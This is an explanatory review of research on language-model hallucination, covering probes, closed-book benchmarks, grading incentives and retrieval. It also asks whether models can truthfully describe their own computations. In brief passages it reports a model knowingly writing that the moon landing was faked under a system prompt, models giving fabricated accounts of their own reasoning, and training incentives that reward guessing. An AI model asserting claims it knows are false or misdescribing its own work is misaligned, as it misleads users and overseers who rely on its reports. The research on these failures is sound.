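Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested whether another model could find the exact token where a hallucination begins. They had the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 read text written by Mistral-7B. Because such tokens are rare, they scored classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, where chance was 0.005. The best classifier reached 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's own. But two simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's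 hidden states than with SmolLM2's, and the test text contained only 57 of these tokens. This is not good evidence that outside models are better at the task, though a much smaller one was at least competitive.

Obeso and colleagues found something similar with more data. Their probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text written by another model, and probes on larger models were better detectors. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text, so one open model could monitor the answers of several others, including models whose hidden states are not accessible.

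### Turning a score into a decision

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities in long answers, Obeso and colleagues' best probe caught about 70% of the hallucinated ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the probe would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag 90, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

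The researchers also used the probe to make Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a difficult factual test, and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. With the probe, it was more accurate on the questions it still answered. However, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff Obeso and colleagues consider impractical for real use.

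A probe can also choose between answers. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and took the one their probe scored highest, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the candidates for questions where the model had failed to produce it. This method therefore can't use much of the hidden knowledge they measured unless the correct answer comes from somewhere other than the model's samples.

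Steering does not seem to draw out hidden knowledge either. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states along the direction that best predicted correct answers, and found no sign that this helped the model recall facts it had previously got wrong. Kazei also steered the model away from refusing on 30 questions it had declined to answer. With the strongest push, 77% of the responses were wrong answers and most of the rest were still refusals, so the model had known few of the answers it declined to give.

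Associated hallucinations are the hardest to deal with, since neither a probe nor training the model to decline separates them well from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues recommend also checking answers against an external source, for example with a fact-checking tool or a document search.

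## How reliable are the facts a model recalls without looking them up?

A closed-book test gives a model factual questions but no documents or web search, so the model has to answer from what is stored in its parameters. The test covers every step from recognising the entity to writing the answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. It allows a model to decline, and reports three measures. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of wrong ones and $N$ the number of questions, they are

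$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N - c}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{N}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. The other failures are refusals and partial answers.

The current leaderboard uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67) at its highest reasoning setting. These scores imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Gemini 4 Argon has one of the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Its accuracy can be at most about 66%, because versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores and the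 third is 64.

The table compares them with Claude Opus 4.1, which led the original version of the test in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports its accuracy as 36%, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reports a net score just above zero. The remaining figures are calculated from the reported ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
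|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | at most 66% | at most 4% | about a third or more |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025, original questions) | 36% | roughly a third | roughly a third |

No single score fully describes how reliable a model's recall is. Hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer, but not how many answers it knows. Fable 5.2's rate (about 57%) is no better than Opus 4.1's (about half), although Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers. It fails on few questions, but guesses on more than half of those. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

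A different problem with the net score is that one wrong answer exactly cancels one right answer. Suppose Argon is close to its limit, with 65% correct and 1% wrong. Fable 5.2 then leads by 67 to 64. If a wrong answer counts twice as much as a right one, Argon leads by 63 to 55. A reader may care more about how often a model is right when it does answer, which for Fable 5.2 is 79 out of 91, or about 87%.

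Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer of the public questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's but within the margin of error, so the net score alone doesn't show this change in behaviour. If the two models knew roughly the same facts, the extra answers were right about as often as they were wrong.

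### Which facts go wrong

These percentages apply to deliberately hard questions. For FACTS Parametric, another closed-book test, the researchers started with questions that reflect what many users want to know and kept the ones that were still difficult for models (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). So 79% accuracy on hard questions doesn't mean that a fifth of everyday answers are wrong or missing.

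Popularity has the best-documented effect on recall accuracy. In early studies of smaller models, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with the number of training documents about a fact, and Mallen and colleagues found that it rose steeply with the popularity of the entity. More recent work on small models, such as Brzezinka's on Polish entities, has found the same pattern. The usual explanation is that models never properly learned the rarer facts.

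Missing knowledge now explains only a small part of the strongest models' errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 4 million responses from 13 models to separate facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in the test, and many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures of recall.

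Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of these failures, so a closed-book score depends on how much a model is allowed to reason as well as on what it has stored. Reasoning could help by supplying more cues. For example, a model that can't go directly from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son, because of the reversal curse, might list famous actors and recall the mother of each.

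Accuracy depends on the relation, partly because some answers are easier to guess. There are only a few plausible countries for a town with a Spanish name, but thousands of plausible birth dates for an actor. Other questions have several right answers, and a grader that accepts any one of them will miss incomplete responses. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests little-known facts on which reliable sources give more than one account. It counts a response as complete if the response contains every account, partial if it contains only some, and failed if it contains none or adds anything false. If 20 of 100 responses are complete, 30 partial and 50 failed, a lenient grader would report 50% accuracy, although only 40% of the responses it accepted were complete.

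Mythos 5.1 can't recall anything that happened after its training data ends in June 2026. Facts that changed shortly before then are probably difficult too, because most of the training text still gives the old value. FACTS Parametric avoids this problem by including only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model answers questions like "Who runs this company?", where the answer may have changed since training.

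The earlier tests with alternative names and invented entities showed that the wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. Instructions can also lead a model to make false statements about things it knows. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) pushed it to, even though the model recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false.

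### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when they can't recall a fact, instead of declining to answer, because training and grading both reward guessing. As an illustration, they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about training concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. It can still learn what a birthday looks like, so it produces plausible dates. The researchers proved that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if every training document were true. The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on next-word prediction.

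An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), estimated how often this should happen. Among facts of this kind in the training text, the share that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much is missing from the text, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find more. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text has to leave some probability for facts that aren't in the text. Because it can't distinguish those facts from false statements, most of that probability goes to false statements. Its hallucination rate should therefore be close to the share of facts that appear only once.

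As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the theory defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, even if those statements are true. Repeating a mistake from Wikipedia doesn't count as hallucination. The theory also describes a model that generates text without a prompt. It explains well why basic training leaves a model prone to invention, but it doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will give a wrong answer, because further training can teach the chatbot to decline to answer.

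The argument about grading is easier to check. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$E = p - \lambda(1 - p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, as in the net score, a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, it has to be at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows the expected score for a confident answer, a doubtful one, and a random guess at someone's birthday:

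| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |

Most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model to guess, even about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing benchmarks, so its test penalises wrong answers. When the test appeared, the best models scored barely above zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored nearly as well.

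Guessing has since become much less common in at least one family of models. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon less than a year later. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the new model's higher overall score to this change. The drop shows that a very high rate of guessing is not a fixed property of language models. It also fits the incentive argument, because a test that penalised errors had appeared in the meantime, but it doesn't establish that the test was the cause.

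One objection to the incentive argument is that a penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only when the model's estimate of its own accuracy is low enough. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that its answer is right, but the true chance is 40%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model's estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points from answering, but it actually loses 1.4 on average. The associated hallucinations that resemble correct recall, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, are probably often of this kind. Better grading would reduce them only if it also led developers to improve the model's estimates of its own accuracy.

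It is also unclear how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. A penalty of 1 still makes it worthwhile to give an answer that has a 51% chance of being right, which would suit a pub quiz but not a question about the dose of a medicine. A test that allows only an answer or a refusal also gives no credit for a reply such as "probably 1987, but check this", which many people would prefer to either. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep refusals low whatever the benchmarks reward, since people may switch to a chatbot that always answers.

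Researchers also disagree about when a model should decline to answer. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) searches a model's training data for each answer. By its definition of honesty, the model should answer correctly if a document contains the necessary information and say "I don't know" if none does. A lucky guess therefore doesn't count as honesty. But if Calderon and colleagues are right that a model often can't recall things it has stored, this definition would penalize the model for admitting that it can't answer in those cases.

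### What a source adds

Grounding means giving the model documents to answer from, usually through a search. It helps with rare and recent facts, because the model no longer has to recall them. It also means the user can check a fact such as a birth date against the sentence that states it, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory alone.

Retrieval improves accuracy less when the model can already recall the answers. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested this by removing the retrieved documents and checking how many of its correct answers the model could still give. It could still give most of them on KILT, a set of tasks based on Wikipedia, but almost none on LOONG, whose questions include financial figures from long reports.

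The standard prompt told the model not to use its own knowledge, and without the documents, its answers suggested that it had none. It revealed what it knew only when the prompt asked for a best guess. A correct answer with a link beside it may therefore have come from memory, and a test of retrieval has to rule that out.

Developers have been improving both recall and search, though not equally. Google DeepMind (2025) scores recall, search and the use of supplied documents separately. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall and 55% fewer on search. No model reached 70% on the combined score, which also covers questions about images, but those results are a year old.

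Even with search, an answer can go wrong in several ways. The Volvo B58, the bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, shows how they differ:

| Error | What happens when someone asks who makes the Volvo B58 |
|---|---|
| Wrong document | The search returns a page about BMW's engine |
| Misread document | The page lists several buses, and the model gives the maker of another one |
| Memory overrides the document | The page names Volvo Buses, but the model writes "BMW" |
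| Unsupported citation | The answer is right, but the linked page doesn't mention the maker |

A user who only checks that the answer has a link will miss all four. Checking that the page contains the answer catches the last two but may miss the others, because a page about the engine does name BMW and a list of buses does contain the wrong maker. The user also has to confirm that the passage is about the right B58.

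Misreading seems to be a separate problem from guessing. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, in which other models carried out about 4,100 investigations, the model misrepresented files, tool output or earlier messages significantly less often than previous Claude models. However, it guessed more often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. Results like the audit's are therefore more relevant than closed-book scores to an organisation that will always supply documents. Some tests of professional work now treat such errors as disqualifying. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

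Stored knowledge may also make it harder for a model to judge how well a document supports an answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on anonymised text so that they would learn language but few facts. In a 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM, accuracy on one closed-book test fell from 34.7% to 3.9%. When these models answered from a supplied text, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.128 to 0.091, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.742 to 0.781. The models may have improved because they had fewer stored facts competing with the text, or because anonymised training text gave them more practice at using context.

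A model that always followed the document would also make mistakes, because documents can be wrong and several websites may copy the same error.

### When the model plainly knows the name

Suppose a chatbot, asked about a minor composer, correctly describes her operas and teachers, then gives 1931 as the year she died. The correct details are good evidence that the model has identified the right person and that its training data contained a fair amount about her. The year is therefore more likely to be right than it would be for a composer the model had no information about. If the model is one of the strongest current ones, it has probably stored the year too.

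A model has to recall a date separately from a composer's operas, so naming the operas correctly is little evidence that it got the date right. LLaMA-3-8B often gave the wrong parents, spouses and birth dates, even for famous people. Today's best models do much better, but they still state their mistakes as confidently as their correct answers.

Getting an answer instead of a refusal is more reassuring with some models than with others. On the hard questions in AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or answered in part, so getting a date from it adds little reassurance. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses wrongly when it lacks an answer, so getting a date from it adds more. A model may refuse even when it has the fact, so it may be worth asking again with more context or more time to reason. If the date matters, the user should ask for a source and read the sentence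 that gives the date, to make sure it is about the composer and not someone with the same name.

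## Can a model say truthfully how it categorised a prompt?

Many descriptions of language models extracting entities and classifying intent come from the models themselves. For example, a chatbot asked how it handled "What currency is used in Japan?" might reply that it identified "Japan" as an entity, recognised a request for a fact and found the relation between the country and its currency. Textbooks and blog posts describe language processing in these terms, so a model that learned from such text could write this reply without consulting its own hidden states, even though the reply reads like an observation.

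While a model writes its explanation, attention can still draw on the hidden states at the tokens of the original question, so the model could in principle consult them. But ordinary training does little to make it describe them accurately. Basic training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and the people who later rate its answers can't see whether an explanation matches the computation, so they may rate one that only sounds right as highly as a true one.

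### An addition explained the wrong way

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced the route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The model works out the sum's rough size and its last digit in parallel. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these two results give 95.

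When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They checked that the model had used the same parallel paths in this conversation. Its remark about the ones digits is close to what happened, but the rest describes a procedure it didn't follow.

"How did you get that?" can also be a request to justify an answer, and the schoolbook method does that well. One sum in a small model from 2024 shows that a model can do a task one way and fluently describe another, though it doesn't show that all self-reports are false.

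### Soccer and rugby

Some self-reports depend on the state they describe. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens listed "Soccer" among the words the model was disposed to say, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction at every token, the model answered that it had been thinking of rugby. Anthropic argues that if the lens showed only a record of a decision made elsewhere, editing that record would not have changed the answer.

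Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also built a fuller representation of each concept from the model's hidden states just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. Only 6 to 7% of the variance in this representation lay in the J-space, the part made up of lens directions. Swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest succeeded in 5%. Most of what the model encodes about a concept such as soccer therefore has little effect on this kind of report.

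The researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on what the model says, so the swap may simply have changed the next word. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. They told the model that someone might have injected a thought into it, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" only at the tokens of the user's message. They started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete it. In most trials the model named the right word, and the injection didn't make it produce the word earlier in the reply. This is good evidence that a model can report a concept from an earlier hidden state, although the experiment doesn't test whether the model would have noticed the injection unprompted.

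These experiments cover reports of single concepts that have their own word. They don't show that a model can describe how it arrived at a concept, as the question about the addition required. They also don't extend to categories that a model uses without labelling them. For example, Claude correctly predicted an adjective, "unacceptable", as the next word of a passage, but the lens showed "adjective" in that passage only when the researchers asked for the word's part of speech. Claude similarly kept to a line width while the lens showed no numbers.

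If a user asks a chatbot whether it treated a message as a complaint, the chatbot may classify the message for the first time in order to answer. The classification could be correct without being a record of anything the model did earlier.

### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, researchers can add training that does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured what happens inside a model with standard interpretability methods, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to state the results in words. The copy learned three tasks:

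- Describe a feature. The copy receives a direction in place of a token and writes what activates it, such as "city names".
- Predict the result of patching. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", it says whether and how the answer changes when a hidden state from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the original one.
- Predict the effect of a hint. For a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B", it says whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

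They gave a different model the same training for comparison. The target was Llama-3.1-8B for feature descriptions and Qwen3-8B for the other tasks, and each served as the other's outside explainer. The scores for descriptions measure similarity to a reference description, and the others are the share of exactly correct explanations:

| Task | Copy of the target, trained | Other model, trained | Target without this training |
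|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | 76 | 70 | 40 (best of five attempts) |
| Predict the result of patching | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Predict the effect of a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The last column is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

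Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the copy's lead to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own internals that other models lack. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, described the target's features just as well as the copy did (77). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74. Having similar hidden states seems to help, and a closely related model has those too.

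A copy of the model can also solve the hint task with no self-observation. It can work out how it would answer the question without the hint, much as someone can predict their own vote by thinking about the candidates. It would do this better than a different model because it shares the original's knowledge and tendencies.

### What would count as introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strict sense. A report must depend on information about the model's internal states that the input alone doesn't supply. The model must also represent something about those states, not just use them. For example, a model uses its hidden states when it labels a film review as negative, but nobody takes this as evidence of introspection.

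They found that some published tests do not establish even the first condition. In one, a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its hidden states favoured each answer. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the stored answer and 42% about the one in the prompt. Linear probes given only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome" scored 57% and 50%. The model could therefore have made its predictions from the names alone, without using information about how it had resolved the conflict.

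Singh and colleagues also examined whether models can notice an injected thought, which the "lightning" experiment did not test. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished steered runs from normal ones better than chance. The researchers then added runs in which they left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injection in these runs too. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt and manipulated hidden states, they could not reliably tell the two apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

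Smaller models could not do even that in Ferrara (2026), *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters had to say whether someone had altered their computation, and they did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). In two of the models, a linear probe on the hidden states was right 75% and 96% of the time, and a model fine-tuned for the task reported the changes almost perfectly. The hidden states contained the information, but without special training the models' answers didn't reflect it. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did partly reflect it (AUROC 0.65), although its answer never varied.

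For many practical purposes, a model doesn't need to meet the condition of representing its own states. If a chatbot's account reliably matched how it had categorised a message, the account would be useful whatever mechanism produced it. The condition about information matters more to users, because an account that anyone could have predicted from the message gives them no new information.

### Accurate reports can come later than the behaviour

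Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave a model preferences that nobody could guess from the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had random weights $p_i$ for five attributes, such as price and noise, and preferred the object with the higher score

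$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the object's value for attribute $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The training data contained only choices and never mentioned the weights.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights. They then compared the stated weights $\tilde{p}$ with the weights $\hat{p}$ that best explained its actual choices:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p}).$$

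| Training checkpoint | Match between choices and intended preferences | Faithfulness of self-report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model followed the preferences well but could barely describe them. Its reports became accurate later, although the researchers never trained it on reports. This suggests that a model's competence at a task is weak evidence that it can explain what it is doing. Among the Qwen3 models, only the largest showed this late improvement, and the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness scores. Gemma-4 31B also learned to report accurately, but without the delay.

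The improvement may depend on where the model stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the earlier one. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough for the layers that produce reports. In support of this, Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

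They also tested whether the same parts of the trained weights affected both choices and reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one model on top of each of two checkpoints. The average similarity between the parts used for the two tasks was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. A test like this could help assess self-reports that nobody can check directly. However, all the accurate models shared one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones shared the other, so the 32 pairs are not fully independent. The preferences were also simple rules added by fine-tuning, and models may report their ordinary ways of sorting prompts differently.

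### Tools that translate hidden states into sentences

Researchers can also give a hidden state to a second language model, called a verbaliser, and have it describe the contents. But the verbaliser has its own knowledge, and the hidden state contains much of the input text. A correct description may come from either and reveal nothing about what the original model knew or did.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two verbalisers with a model that saw only the text, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, the verbalisers averaged 64% and 38%, and the text-only model averaged 64%. The researchers also reconstructed the input text from a whole layer of hidden states and answered from the reconstruction, which matched the better verbaliser on most of the questions.

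They then taught a target model the favourite foods, drinks and games of invented people. Neither verbaliser recovered any of these facts from the target's hidden states. In the reverse experiment, they taught such facts to the verbalisers but not to the target. A faithful translation of the target's hidden states should have contained none of them, yet the verbalisers gave the favourite food they had been taught 38% and 45% of the time. The verbalisers had evidently recognised the name and supplied the food from their own weights. The failure to recover facts in the first experiment is less conclusive, because a linear probe on the target's hidden states also did poorly in a related test.

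A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for labelled descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser to describe a hidden state $h$ and a second model to rebuild it from the description alone. The verbaliser's main reward is

$$-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state, so a description scores well if it helps the second model, whether or not it is true.

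The descriptions can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. They also warn that descriptions often have the right theme but made-up details.

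Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four autoencoders released by Anthropic. The input text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. For a sentence that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Even so, a separate model could use the descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim may still be true of the model being described, which may represent something the text never mentions, but that doesn't justify three wrong names for a person whose name the text gives.

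An accurate reconstruction does not show that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which researchers began training with deliberately false descriptions. Over 99% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variation in hidden states, compared with 70% for a normal one. Most of the useful information may have been in the last part of each description, which usually quoted the final token correctly.

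*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes reconstructing the input text from a hidden state and having a separate model answer questions from that reconstruction alone. A person can inspect the reconstruction before relying on an answer, which makes invented details easier to catch. But the answers describe only the text that the hidden state preserves, which is little help to a user who already has the prompt and wants to know how the model categorised it.
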